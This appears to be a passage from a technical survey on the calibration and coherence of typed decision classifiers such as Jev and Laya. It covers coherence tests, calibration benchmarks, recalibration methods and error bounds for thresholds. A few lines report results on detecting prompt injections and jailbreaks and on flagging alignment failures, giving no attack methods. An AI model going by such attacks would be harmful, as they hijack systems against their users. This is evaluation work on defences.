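Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested the rule about splitting options on 2,500 texts from three datasets whose labels belong to broader categories. In CLINC150, for example, 150 kinds of request to a virtual assistant fall into ten domains. Joy asked for a label directly, then for the category, and then for a label within each category, assuming the text belonged there. A category's probability should equal the sum of its labels' probabilities, and each label's probability should equal its category's probability times the label's probability within that category.

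| | TREC | CLINC150 | MASSIVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev: category disagreement | 0.219 | 0.349 | 0.257 |
| Jev: accuracy, asked directly | 72.2% | 91.0% | 83.3% |
| Jev: accuracy, through categories | 60.4% | 68.1% | 66.9% |
| Laya: category disagreement | 0.424 | 0.587 | 0.689 |
| Laya: accuracy, asked directly | 28.8% | 23.1% | 23.8% |
| Laya: accuracy, through categories | 34.4% | 44.4% | 33.0% |

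Category disagreement is the share of probability that would have to move between categories for the two ways of asking to agree. On CLINC150, it was more than a third for Jev, even though 91% of Jev's direct answers were right.

One of the texts was "can you help me pay my electricity bill". When asked directly for the label, Jev gave the right one, "pay bill", a probability of 1.00. When asked for a category, it gave the highest probability to "utility" and zero to "banking", the dataset's category for bill payments. The two-stage method multiplies by the category's probability, so the zero ruled out "pay bill" and the method chose "calculator". Most people would probably call an electricity bill a utility matter, so part of the disagreement comes from category names that describe their contents badly. Joy's figures are better evidence about two-stage routing than about coherence in the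 strict sense. Laya did better with two stages, probably because it handles long lists of options poorly.

### Problems with a known probability

Coherence tests can show that at least one of two answers is wrong, but not which one. If the tester knows the true probability, they can measure each answer's error separately.

Islam quotes a test, posted as a GitHub issue, that asked Jev 400 times which face a fair die would show. Jev chose face 1 every time, with an average probability of 82.9%, and was right 19.0% of the time. That is 76 correct answers, which is within the normal range for chance when 67 are expected. Face 1 is as good a choice as any other, so the only mistake is the probability, which should have been 16.7%.

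Porcedda wrote 92 problems for *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, with difficulty ranging from a state that simply gives the probability to repeated applications of Bayes' rule. Jev's Nouls were off by 0.08 on average, its Scores by 0.11 and its Choices between True and False by 0.24. Porcedda suggests that Jev has a third answer in mind, "uncertain", which the Choice leaves out before rescaling the other two. For a statement with a true probability of 0.40, the fitted version of this idea puts 0.40 on true, 0.367 on uncertain and 0.233 on false, so the Choice returns

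0.40 / (0.40 + 0.233) = 0.63

Reversing this formula halves the Choice's average error, to 0.12. The formula is less convincing as an explanation of what happens inside Jev, because the only reason to take all the uncertain probability from the "false" side is that doing so fits the data. A preference for the word "True" might produce a similar curve. Whatever the cause, the curve implies serious incoherence. It turns 0.40 into 0.63 and 0.60 into 0.86, so a statement and its negation, asked as two Choices, would get probabilities that sum to about 1.49.

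Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, generated 1,000 small worlds, each with four groups of objects and often some evidence about an object drawn at random. In one of them, the evidence is a sensor reading:

| Group | Objects | Chance of this reading | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67 | 0.5 | 33.5 |
| 2 | 85 | 0.9 | 76.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 79 | 0.5 | 39.5 |

The probability that the object came from group 1 or 2 is (33.5 + 76.5) / 158.5, or 0.694. Jev gave 0.84 as a Noul and 0.97 as a Choice with two options. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and passing the question to a person has a loss of 0.10, so a program should answer by itself only when the probability of being right is at least 0.90. The program would pass the question to a person if it used the Noul, but would answer yes if it used the Choice, with an expected loss of 0.306.

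Over all 1,000 worlds, answers to the two question types differed by 0.194 on average, and switching between the types changed the program's action in 32.8% of cases. The probability given for an event differed from the sum of the probabilities given for its parts by 0.175. The request defines every group, so badly named categories can't explain that gap, though they may explain the one in Joy's test.

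The gap between two answers puts a lower limit on their average error. Answers of 0.84 and 0.97 are 0.13 apart, so they must be wrong by at least 0.065 on average, whatever the correct answer is. Their actual average error was 0.211. Across the four models that Chen and Li tested, disagreement accounted for between 11% and 52% of the error. Two answers that agree may share a mistake. Kev, an open model, gave Nouls and Choices that differed by only 0.063, but its average error on these questions was 0.294, compared with 0.186 for Jev.

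### Whether chance problems are a fair test

One reasonable objection is that Jev isn't meant for predicting dice. A classifier learns from examples in which the text supports one of the answers, and the text of a die question supports none of them over the others. As with the label proportions it misjudged, Jev may have given 82.9% in answer to a different question, namely which option to pick.

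But Jev's own Noul results count against this defence. In *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) described bags of coloured tokens, such as one with 12 red, 5 green, 2 blue and 1 yellow, and asked about the colour of a token drawn at random. Jev 1.13's average error was 0.034 when each colour had a separate Noul and 0.210 when a single Choice covered all four. The model could evidently turn counts into probabilities, and failed to do so only in the Choice. With version 1.14, the Choice's error fell to 0.037, so the fault was not inherent in this kind of model, and the poor results for version 1.13 don't apply to the current one. Nobody outside TypeSafe knows whether the company trained the new version on such puzzles. If it did, the improvement might not extend to tickets.

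The idea that a Choice reports the best guess doesn't explain every result either. In Porcedda's problems, the best guess about a statement with a probability of 0.40 is "false", but Jev leaned towards "true".

Chance problems seem a fair test of the narrow claim that the number attached to an option is its probability given the text. A developer who writes a base rate into the state relies on that claim. But chance problems are a poor guide to how well a model judges ambiguous language. On the bag problems, OpenAI's Decisions API had an average error of 0.001 with yes-or-no questions and 0.161 with Choices. On sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled, its yes-or-no answers did worse than its Choices, with an average distance from the people's distribution of 0.306, against 0.260.

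### One Choice or several Nouls

A developer can use a Choice to ask which of four teams should handle a ticket, or use Nouls to ask about each team separately. A bounced payout might concern both billing and technical, so two Nouls can properly be near 1, while a Choice has to divide its probability between the two teams. According to Li and colleagues, TypeSafe describes a Choice as relative to its options and a Noul as absolute, and advises against reusing a threshold from one type with the other. If exactly one team can be right, though, both ways of asking should give the same probabilities.

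Zhou and colleagues tested 13 systems on the bags and on two other kinds of problem with exact answers. One of these described 100 chats by the turn at which the customer first became angry, and asked how likely a customer was to be angry by a given turn. These are some of the average errors:

| | Bags, Noul | Bags, Choice | Chats, Noul | Chats, Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.034 | 0.210 | 0.033 | 0.195 |
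| Jev 1.14 | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 0.001 | 0.161 | 0.000 | 0.154 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 0.122 | 0.109 | 0.191 | 0.040 |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 0.136 | 0.224 | 0.399 | 0.262 |

Neither type is better in general. Four of the 13 systems, including d1, did better with Nouls on one kind of problem and with Choices on another. The difference can decide whether a model is worth using. The researchers checked whether each probability led to the same decision as the exact probability at five thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. OpenAI's yes-or-no answers led to the wrong decision 0.1% of the time, and its Choices did so 16.5% of the time. Ignoring the text and giving every option the same probability led to the wrong decision 13.9% of the time. Three systems did worse than this baseline with both types.

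*TypedBench* (Zhou et al., 2026), a benchmark that also varies wording, found almost no difference between the probabilities each model gave for a yes-or-no question and for the same question posed as a two-option Choice. Other tests do find a difference, so its size probably depends on the task.

An obvious repair is to ask a Noul for each option and divide each probability by the total. If the four colours get 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 1.3, red becomes 0.54. On the bags, the rescaled probabilities were more accurate than the original Choice for 10 of the 13 systems, but on the human-labelled sentence pairs they were less accurate for 5. For Jev in Li and colleagues' test, rescaling moved the Nouls slightly further from the Choice, increasing the average gap from 0.091 to 0.096. Adjusting the original Choice with a temperature fitted on labelled sentence pairs reduced its error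 for all 13 systems.

Averaging a Noul and a Choice also has mixed results. In the worlds of Chen and Li, with a cost of 0.10 for asking a person, Jev's Nouls led to an average cost of 0.0965 per decision, its Choices to 0.1705, and the average of the two to 0.0989. Using the Nouls alone was therefore best, but a developer needs labelled examples or exact answers to find out which type is better.

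### Option order, bundled questions and repeated requests

The order of the options shouldn't affect the answer, but it often does. Joy shuffled the specific labels for 90 texts four times each. Jev's top label changed in 5.8% of comparisons on CLINC150 and on MASSIVE, and in 20.0% on TREC, where many of the labels are cryptic abbreviations. Laya's top label changed in 62% to 77% of comparisons, so with long lists its answers depend partly on the order in which the developer typed the options.

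As far as anyone has measured, bundling questions into one request doesn't affect Jev's answers. When Li and colleagues sent all ten questions about an item together, the answers differed from those to separate requests by 0.0116 on average, about as much as the answers to two identical requests differed (0.0118). Not all models isolate questions in this way. *JevBench* (2026) tested models for consistency on 240 artificial cases and found that 19 of 21 gave the same answers whether or not other questions were included. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited seven open models and found that on some of them an extra question could change an answer without any warning. If a network reads all the questions in one sequence, the second question is part of the input it uses to answer the first.

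Identical requests to Jev return slightly different numbers. When Li and colleagues repeated requests, only 39.1% of the answers matched exactly. These differences matter near a threshold. The payout ticket's 0.89 was 0.01 below the threshold for a quick reply. Repeated answers differ by about that much on average, so a second request might well have put the ticket at the front of the queue.

Some services' answers change more over longer periods. Zhou and colleagues repeated their questions after about 11 days under the same model names. Jev 1.13's answers moved by 0.009 on average, while those of d1-ultra, a larger model from Liquid AI, moved by 0.065. In d1-ultra's first run, Nouls were more accurate than Choices on the bags, but in one of two later runs this was reversed. A developer who had chosen Nouls based on the first run would have been using the less accurate type in that later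 run.

### When the right answer isn't on the list

A Choice returns the probability of each option, assuming that one of them is right. Brom and Weigang make this explicit by defining the models to take the list of options as an input, along with the state and the question.

Take a ticket with probabilities of 0.60 for billing, 0.25 for technical, 0.10 for account and 0.05 for sales, and suppose the developer forgets to list billing. If the scores of the other options stay the same, softmax shares out the missing 0.60 in proportion:

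technical: 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625

account: 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25

sales: 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125

The probability for technical has risen from 0.25 to 0.625, although the ticket hasn't changed. The new number is correct as a conditional probability, the chance that the ticket belongs to technical if it belongs to one of these three teams. To get the unconditional probability, the developer has to multiply it by the chance that the list contains the right team, which is 0.40 here. Even a top probability of 0.97 falls to about 0.78 if one in five such tickets belongs to an unlisted team.

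Published accuracy figures can leave out cases where none of the available answers is right. Before testing, Joy removed the CLINC150 messages that fit none of the 150 labels, because the coherence rules need a complete list. Jev's 91.0% accuracy therefore applies only when the right answer is among the labels.

The "other" option that Jevals recommends works best if the model considers the rest of the list when scoring it, because a description like "none of these" has no meaning alone. Brom and Weigang's definition allows this, but models that score each option separately can't do it. Separate Nouls are an alternative, since all four can be low when no team fits, but Li and colleagues found that Jev's Nouls for single labels tend to be too high.

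### Combining two answers in code

Suppose a coding agent may run a command only if the command is safe and the user has authorised it, and a model gives each condition a probability of 0.9. Many programmers would multiply the two probabilities to get 0.81, which is right only if the conditions are independent.

Among 100 such commands, 10 are unsafe and 10 are unauthorised. If no command is both, 20 fail at least one condition and 80 pass. If the same 10 commands are unsafe and unauthorised, 90 pass. The two probabilities therefore allow anything from 0.8 to 0.9, and the general rule is

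max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

If two conditions each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that both hold is between 0.8 and 0.9, so multiplying them to get 0.81 causes little error. The range widens quickly with more conditions. With five, the joint probability can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, and multiplication gives 0.59. With ten, it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, and multiplication gives 0.35. Mistakes about the same text often occur together, because one misread sentence can spoil several answers. When they do, the product is too low. A program that must not overestimate the joint probability can use the lower limit, which is valid however the conditions are related.

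Even the limits depend on both probabilities being right across the commands where both statements got 0.9. Calibration on each question separately doesn't ensure this.

The developer could instead ask a single Noul about both conditions. In Chen and Li's worlds, Jev's answer to such a combined question fell outside the range set by its separate answers by only 0.02 on average. The developer could also ask for the probability that the command is safe, then for the probability that the user authorised it assuming it is safe, and multiply the two. This is valid for any coherent set of probabilities, even if the conditions aren't independent, but Jev's product differed from its direct answer by 0.084 on average. Joy's two-stage method relies on the same rule, and it lowered Jev's accuracy by between 12 and 23 points. A developer with some labelled examples can avoid choosing between these methods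 by counting how often both conditions held when the model gave a particular pair of answers.

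## What calibration tests have found

A calibration test needs questions with known answers, because two of a model's answers can be consistent with each other and both be wrong. Testers have taken the known answers from human readers, from the labels of public datasets, and from rules that compute the answer to a generated case. Their results for Jev, nearly all from version 1.13, seem to contradict each other.

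### Bank messages and crash reports

Islam gave Jev 1,232 customer messages from Banking77, a public dataset that assigns each message one of 77 intents. Jev chose the right intent for 79.5% of them, but its average stated confidence was 88.1%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.086. Most of the miscalibration was in the middle of the confidence scale. Answers with a confidence of 1.0, which made up 41% of the total, were nearly always right, while those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time.

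Rafe and Das found a different pattern when they had Jev answer 16 yes-or-no questions about Texas crash reports, such as whether a driver was using a phone. Three people with graduate training in transportation safety answered the same questions for 400 of the reports without seeing Jev's answers. They were told to label what the report states, not what probably happened. This produced 2,416 usable judgments, which Rafe and Das weighted to represent a random sample of 150,000 reports.

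They then fitted a line relating the log-odds of the true frequency to the log-odds of Jev's probability:

log-odds of true frequency = a + b × log-odds of stated probability

A calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. For Jev, the intercept a was −0.82 and the slope b was 1.63. Putting some probabilities through the formula gives:

| Jev's probability | Frequency on the fitted line |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.004 |
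| 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 |

A slope above 1 means Jev's probabilities are not extreme enough. The negative intercept means they are also too high for most of the range. Jev's probabilities for these statements averaged 4.8%, but only 2.7% of the statements were true. An agency that added up the probabilities to estimate the number of crashes would get a total about 80% too high.

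The ECE in this study was only 0.0231, about a quarter of the figure for the bank messages, but this doesn't mean Jev is better calibrated on crash reports. The answer to most of the questions was obviously "no", which left little room for a large average error.

Rafe and Das put the same questions to two text models and asked them to write a probability. They scored accuracy with F1, which falls when a model wrongly flags a case or misses one it should have flagged. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with an F1 of 0.967 against 0.908 for Jev, but its ECE was slightly higher than Jev's, at 0.0282. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest F1, 0.885, but also by far the lowest ECE, 0.0027, so at least on this task, its written probabilities were better calibrated than the ones Jev returned directly.

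### Both patterns in one benchmark

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* uses the same method across 37 public datasets and 346,009 requests, and shows that Jev's errors depend strongly on the type of question.

On Choice questions, Jev was overconfident on 20 of 22 datasets. Half of these datasets had an ECE of 0.03 or less, but a few had a much higher ECE, and the average was 0.061. On eight datasets with a single yes-or-no question, Jev leaned slightly towards no. It gave yes an average probability of 46.5%, while yes was the right answer 51.8% of the time. When a request had a separate Noul for each of many labels, as in the test with 28 emotions, the average probability of yes was 20.9%, but only 4.1% of the labels applied.

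These errors matter to a developer who uses a threshold of 0.5. In a small test on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to take control of an AI model, Jev raised no false alarms but missed half the attacks. It ranked the attacks well above the harmless texts (AUROC 0.982), so a lower threshold would have caught many more. On a dataset of unfair contract terms, the researchers raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.75 by using 1,000 training examples to choose a threshold for each of eight kinds of clause.

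They also measured selective prediction, in which a program acts only on the answers with the highest confidence:

| Dataset | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, most confident half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topics in 205 languages (SIB-200) | 81.5% | 98.2% |
| Bank messages (Banking77) | 79.7% | 96.3% |
| Whether one text follows from another (ANLI) | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Emotions in short messages (Emotion) | 58.5% | 73.3% |

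Confidence helped on all four datasets, even on Emotion, where Jev had its worst ECE (0.279). But a developer who needed 95% accuracy on Emotion would have to send far more than half of the messages to a person.

Brom and Weigang got better results on an easier task. They gave Jev 2,000 voice assistant requests, each in both Portuguese and English, and had it choose between the right intent and four others drawn at random. On the half they kept for reporting results, Jev was right 94.7% of the time in Portuguese and 96.2% in English, with an ECE of about 0.02 in both.

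They also checked TypeSafe's statement that outcomes with a probability of 1.0 "should occur 100% of the time". In Portuguese, 724 of 728 such answers were right, or 99.45%. This contradicts the statement taken literally. But Jev rounds to two decimals, so 1.00 can stand for anything from 0.995 up, and 99.45% is compatible with that. Rounding can't explain Islam's result. Jev gave about 505 of the bank messages a confidence of 1.0 and made about 13 mistakes on them, when rounding would account for only two or three.

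### Questions with computed answers

Dataset labels can be wrong, and Jev may have seen public datasets in training. *TypedBench* avoids both problems by generating new cases and computing each label from a rule stated in the question. One rule sets the priority of a support ticket from 0 to 4. A ticket starts at 0 if the customer only asks a question, at 1 if they want something done, and at 2 if they are blocked or money is at stake. It gains one point if the customer is angry and one point if they are a gold or enterprise customer. For example, a ticket from an angry enterprise customer who wants to change an email address gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

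The researchers tested Jev 1.13.0, two versions of Laya and three sizes of Kev, mostly on 500 cases per task. They compared each expected calibration error (ECE) with its noise floor, the ECE a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance with the same probabilities and number of cases. Jev's ECE was 2.2 times the floor on ticket priority and 4.3 times on detecting phishing emails.

Jev was underconfident on the main ticket and phishing questions, but overconfident when classifying messages to an AI assistant as benign, a jailbreak, a prompt injection or a harmful request. Laya's English version varied more. It was severely overconfident on ticket priority and underconfident on the type of phishing attack, so lowering all of its probabilities would improve its calibration on ticket priority but worsen it on phishing type.

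Wording had a large effect too. When the researchers restated the priority rule without changing its meaning, Jev's accuracy ranged from 70.8% to 94.6%. Deliberately misleading versions lowered accuracy further. Jev could stay calibrated across that 24-point range only if its average top probability moved by the same amount. A calibration result therefore applies to the wording tested, so a developer who edits a question should test it again.

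In another test, the researchers deleted the line giving the customer's tier, so two neighbouring priorities fitted the ticket equally well. A calibrated model should give each about 0.5. Jev gave its first choice 0.89 on average, while the Kev models divided their probability more evenly.

### When using the probabilities costs more

If probabilities are calibrated, a program that picks the action with the lowest expected cost should do at least as well as one that follows the top answer. On ticket priority, *TypedBench* charges 2 for every level by which a program ranks a ticket too low and 1 for every level by which it ranks it too high. Suppose a model gives level 2 a probability of 0.60 and level 3 a probability of 0.40. The expected costs are:

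- choose level 2: 0.40 × 2 = 0.80
- choose level 3: 0.60 × 1 = 0.60

The program therefore chooses level 3. But if the model is underconfident and level 2 is right for 90% of such tickets, the average loss is 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 for level 2 and 0.90 for level 3.

This is roughly what happened to Jev. The table shows the cost per 10,000 tickets:

| Model | Following the top answer | Minimising expected cost |
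| --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 1,080 | 2,300 |
| Kev-9B | 4,780 | 7,960 |
| Kev-4B | 8,980 | 5,000 |
| Kev-0.8B | 13,580 | 9,860 |

Using the probabilities doubled Jev's cost, mostly because it moved tickets that were already at the right level. It did help the two smaller Kev models, whose top answers were wrong so often that using even poor probabilities gave better results.

On phishing, a missed attack cost 20 and a false alarm cost 1, so a program should flag any email with a probability of phishing above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev gave almost every legitimate email a higher probability than that, so the program flagged 498 of 500 emails. The published costs imply that following the top answer missed 8 attacks, while using the probabilities missed none but raised 241 false alarms. Using the probabilities cost about 50% more, but that difference is less certain than the one for tickets because it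 could be due to chance and one email template accounts for most of the loss.

These results show that underconfidence can be harmful when one of the two possible mistakes is worse than the other, although people often treat it as the safe kind of error. In other tasks the probabilities are useful. Zhuang and colleagues used Jev's probabilities to decide how many search results to return for each query, and got an F1 of 0.638, against 0.506 when they always returned ten.

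### Why the results disagree

One possible explanation is the number of options, since Islam gave Jev 77 and Brom and Weigang gave it five. These results from the 37-dataset benchmark count against it:

| Dataset | Options | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | 151 | 89.5% | 0.025 |
| Bank messages (Banking77) | 77 | 79.7% | 0.087 |
| Emotions (Emotion) | 6 | 58.5% | 0.279 |
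| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 4 | 86.7% | 0.015 |
| Inference in African and other languages (AfriXNLI) | 3 | 64.0% | 0.165 |

Jev was well calibrated with 151 options but badly calibrated with three. The figures for the bank messages almost match Islam's, so the two teams' methods don't explain why Islam's result looks worse than others. Across the Choice datasets, ECE was high where accuracy was low. More options can make a question harder, but the effect depends on how much the options overlap. Many of the 77 banking intents are similar. When Brom and Weigang replaced some of their random options with intents from the same topic, Jev's accuracy fell by about four points.

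Wrong labels also make a model look overconfident. If a tenth of a dataset's labels are wrong, a model that is right 99% of the time will agree with only about 89% of them. Emotion takes its labels from hashtags, so wrong labels may account for some of Jev's large error there. In the crash study, Rafe and Das could compare Jev's answers to nine of the questions with the state's crash database. The database had no record of 41% of the factors Jev reported, but the human readers confirmed 59% of these, so the database had probably missed them. Even so, Jev's ECE was about the same against the database as against the readers for most questions, probably because nearly all the other answers were easy noes.

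Base rates explain much of the variation between yes-or-no tests. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) uses Jev to detect alignment failures, in which an AI system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The ECE was 0.047 across all benchmarks combined, but the median within a single benchmark was 0.168, compared with about 0.074 expected from chance alone. Jev ranked cases well (median AUROC 0.905), but its average probability typically differed from the share of positive cases by 12.5 percentage points. Molas described the same problem using the example of two companies' spam.

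The problem is much smaller when the text makes the answer clear. *TypedBench* raised the share of angry customers from 20% to 50% and then 80%, and Jev's average probability of anger rose from 0.23 to 0.50 and then 0.77. The messages showed plainly which customers were angry, so Jev didn't need information about how common anger was.

Scoring Jev's confidence field instead of its top probability makes Jev look less confident than it is. With 77 options, the two numbers differ by less than one point in most cases, so this can't explain Islam's result.

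The terms for calibration errors can mislead, because a model whose probabilities of yes are too high can also be underconfident, as Jev was on the crash reports. If Jev gives an event a probability of 0.05 and it happens 3% of the time, the probability of yes is too high. But the probability of the more likely answer, no, is 0.95 when it should be 0.97, so Jev is underconfident.

### Temperature scaling

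A developer who has labelled examples can correct the probabilities before using them. The developer first splits the examples into two sets, one for fitting the correction and one for checking it, because any correction looks good on the data used to fit it.

Temperature scaling fits a single number, the T in the softmax formula. A developer who has only the probabilities can get the same effect by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. With T = 2, this means taking square roots:

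| Team | Before | Square root | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Billing | 0.90 | 0.949 | 0.949 / 1.455 = 0.65 |
| Technical | 0.07 | 0.265 | 0.265 / 1.455 = 0.18 |
| Account | 0.02 | 0.141 | 0.141 / 1.455 = 0.10 |
| Sales | 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.100 / 1.455 = 0.07 |

A temperature above 1 corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence. The developer chooses the temperature that gives the best log score on the fitting examples. Jothi tries eight values from 0.5 to 3 for each question type. Brom and Weigang prove that there is at most one best value if the scores vary, but there may be none. If the model gets every fitting example right, the log score keeps improving as the probabilities approach 1, so a small set of easy examples can make the method fail.

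Temperature scaling works well when a model errs in the same direction throughout. Nandakishore notes that Laya's own documentation tells users to treat its confidence as uncalibrated, and Brom and Weigang show how much one number can repair:

| Version of Laya and language of the text | T | ECE before | ECE after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typed-decisions, English | 0.40 | 0.232 | 0.022 |
| Typed-decisions, Portuguese | 0.55 | 0.158 | 0.041 |
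| Multilingual, Portuguese | 1.77 | 0.110 | 0.045 |
| English, English | 0.75 | 0.059 | 0.047 |

Some groups have large errors that don't show up in the averages. After the correction, the multilingual version's ECE in Portuguese was 0.045 overall but 0.312 for requests about dates and times. Rastogi and Saravia fit a separate temperature for each question type, but note that even this can't correct a model that is overconfident on one data source and underconfident on another within the same question type.

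Temperature scaling also leaves a yes-or-no probability of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct a model that overestimates rare events across the scale. It can't change Jev's exact zeros either, so Brom and Weigang left Jev's probabilities uncorrected. In Islam's test, Jev gave the correct intent a probability of exactly 0 for 6.2% of the messages, about three in ten of its mistakes.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

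Platt scaling corrects Jev's log-odds with the line that Rafe and Das fitted to them. Temperature scaling of a yes-or-no question is the special case in which the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1/T. The intercept lets Platt scaling turn 0.50 into 0.31 on the crash reports.

Rafe and Das fitted the line on half of the reports and tested it on the other half. Across 50 random splits, the ECE fell from 0.0231 to 0.0069. They also fitted a separate line for each of the 11 questions with at least 20 positive cases. This reduced the error for ten of them but raised it slightly for vehicle defects, from 0.0324 to 0.0339.

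A straight line can't follow every pattern. Isotonic regression is more flexible, since it starts from the observed share of right answers at each stated value and merges neighbours only where they are in the wrong order. Suppose a developer has 20 answers at each of three values:

| Stated probability | Right answers | Observed share | Corrected probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
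| 0.7 | 8 of 20 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The answers at 0.7 were right less often than those at 0.6, so the method merges the two groups and gives both 18/40 = 0.45. A developer can no longer set a threshold between them. The method can also fit chance variation, since each step may rest on only a few examples. On the crash reports it reached the same ECE as Platt scaling, 0.0069, so its extra flexibility did not reduce the error there.

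None of these methods gives the model new information. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) reports that temperature scaling lowered the ECE for nearly every model and task, but decision models still had an ECE between 0.031 and 0.105 on social science tasks. In several cases, the model's confidence was only weakly related to whether it was right, so the fitted temperature was the highest available, which flattened the probabilities.

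### How many labels a correction needs

Fitting a single temperature takes few labels. Islam repeated the fit over 50 random splits of the bank messages, and with 50 labels the median ECE on the remaining messages fell from 0.092 to 0.059. With 400 labels it was 0.058. Because the extra labels made almost no difference, most of the remaining error probably comes from the limits of the method. A single temperature can't do much to correct probabilities that are nearly right at the top of the scale and far too high in the middle.

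Rare events need more labels, because a correction must be based on enough cases where the answer is yes. If a factor appears in 0.2% of crash reports, finding 20 examples by random sampling requires reading about 10,000 reports. Rafe and Das needed only 400 because they chose reports from across the range of Jev's probabilities and weighted the results afterwards. At their usual speed, the readers each spent about 3.4 hours labelling. Even so, five of the 16 questions had too few positive cases for their own correction.

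### Using a correction on a new task

A correction is most likely to transfer to a new task that closely resembles the one it was fitted on. Zhuang and colleagues fitted a two-number correction on search queries from a 2019 evaluation, and it also removed much of the error on queries from the 2021 edition.

Other attempts have made calibration worse. *ufakzeka-karar* (2026) describes a Turkish typed decision model whose fitted temperature raised the calibration error from 0.027 to 0.045 on customer support questions it had not trained on. *Releasing the Inner Jev* also found that temperatures fitted on one set of data didn't always suit another. It therefore replaces any temperature below 1 with 1, so that a correction can only lower a model's confidence. This protects against new overconfidence but leaves underconfidence uncorrected.

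Thresholds can fail in the same way. *TypedBench* took the threshold that worked best for detecting angry customers and used it to detect phishing. Jev lost no accuracy compared with a threshold fitted on phishing, but Laya's typed-decisions version lost 23 percentage points. Jev did worse when the language changed instead of the task. Brom and Weigang chose a threshold on English requests that should have kept accepted answers at least 95% accurate, but it met that target in only 8 of 51 other locales.

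A correction can also stop working when the task stays the same but the data change. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) found that a correction fitted to Laya on clean text removed only part of the error on different text. It also cites a study of a security model whose ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.40 as its data changed over time. A developer therefore needs some freshly labelled cases at regular intervals, and a new set whenever the model's version changes.

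## What can be guaranteed, and on what assumptions

A calibration test covers only the tester's examples, while a guarantee is a mathematical result about unseen cases and depends on its assumptions. Some guarantees for typed decision models follow from the software's design and need no data. The rest need labelled examples, and most also require new cases to resemble those examples.

### What the design guarantees

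A softmax over the listed options always gives a valid distribution and an answer from the list, whatever the network's weights are.

Antunes and colleagues prove two more properties of their network. First, the design described earlier gives each option the same probability wherever it appears in the list. Second, the network blocks attention between questions, so a question gets the same answer whether it is asked alone or in a group of fifty. If one decision should depend on another, the developer has to write the first answer into the state of a second request or combine the answers in code. They see this as an advantage because the dependence stays visible.

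A model can also learn to ignore the order of the questions, but this isn't guaranteed. Jothi shuffles the questions while training the smaller Beveridge model, which makes their order less likely to matter.

Even a proof of order independence doesn't rule out sensitivity to wording. Antunes and colleagues cite a comparison in which swapping the descriptions attached to "yes" and "no" changed about half of Jev's answers.

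None of these guarantees ensures that a model's output is accurate. *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a model can return valid distributions and still be systematically overconfident.

### An error bound for a threshold fixed in advance

Suppose a developer decides, before looking at any labels, that the program will act alone whenever the top probability is at least 0.9. They draw recent tickets at random until 300 have met the threshold, label those 300, and find 6 wrong answers. The observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate may be higher.

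The usual way to allow for luck is the Clopper–Pearson bound. It finds the error rate p at which six or fewer errors would turn up in only 5% of samples:

Σ C(300, k) pᵏ (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing over k from 0 to 6

The solution is about 0.039, so the developer can state with 95% confidence that at most 3.9% of accepted answers are wrong. The 95% means that the method gives too low a bound in at most one sample in twenty.

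This bound doesn't require calibrated probabilities, because it counts errors directly. The developer could set the threshold on Jev's confidence field or on any other number. If that number ranks answers badly, the bound still holds, but fewer answers can pass at a given error rate. Jothi instead writes that calibrated confidences let a threshold control the error rate. That is correct if the confidences are calibrated on the developer's own tickets, but the developer needs labels to check this.

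Strict promises take many labels. To promise 95% accuracy with 95% confidence, the developer needs at least 59 accepted answers with no errors, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. One error raises the minimum to 93. Promising 99% accuracy with the same confidence takes at least 299 answers with no errors.

The calculation assumes that the labelled tickets and the new ones are independent draws from the same population. Near-duplicates break this assumption. If 300 tickets consist of 30 automatic alerts that each arrived ten times, they contain about as much information as 30 tickets. *ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) avoids this problem when choosing a threshold by counting all the labelled decisions that its software generated from one template as a single sample.

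Even when the assumption holds, the bound applies only to the average error rate over all accepted answers. All six errors could be on tickets that belonged to sales, and the error rate for sales tickets would then be much higher than 3.9%.

### Choosing the threshold on the same examples

Developers usually choose a threshold by trying many on the labelled examples and keeping the lowest one that seems to meet the target, because a lower threshold lets the program handle more tickets.

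Suppose the target is at most 5% errors, and the true error rate at some threshold is 6%. In a sample of 100 accepted answers, the developer will see five or fewer errors 44% of the time, and the threshold will look acceptable. Trying twenty thresholds gives more chances for one to look better than it is, and searching for an acceptable threshold favors those whose observed error rates are low by chance.

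Brom and Weigang measured how often accepted answers fall short of the guaranteed accuracy with Laya and Jev. In each of 190 evaluations, they drew thousands of sets of labelled examples and chose a threshold on each. Choosing the threshold by the observed error rate failed to meet the guarantee in 147 of the 190 evaluations.

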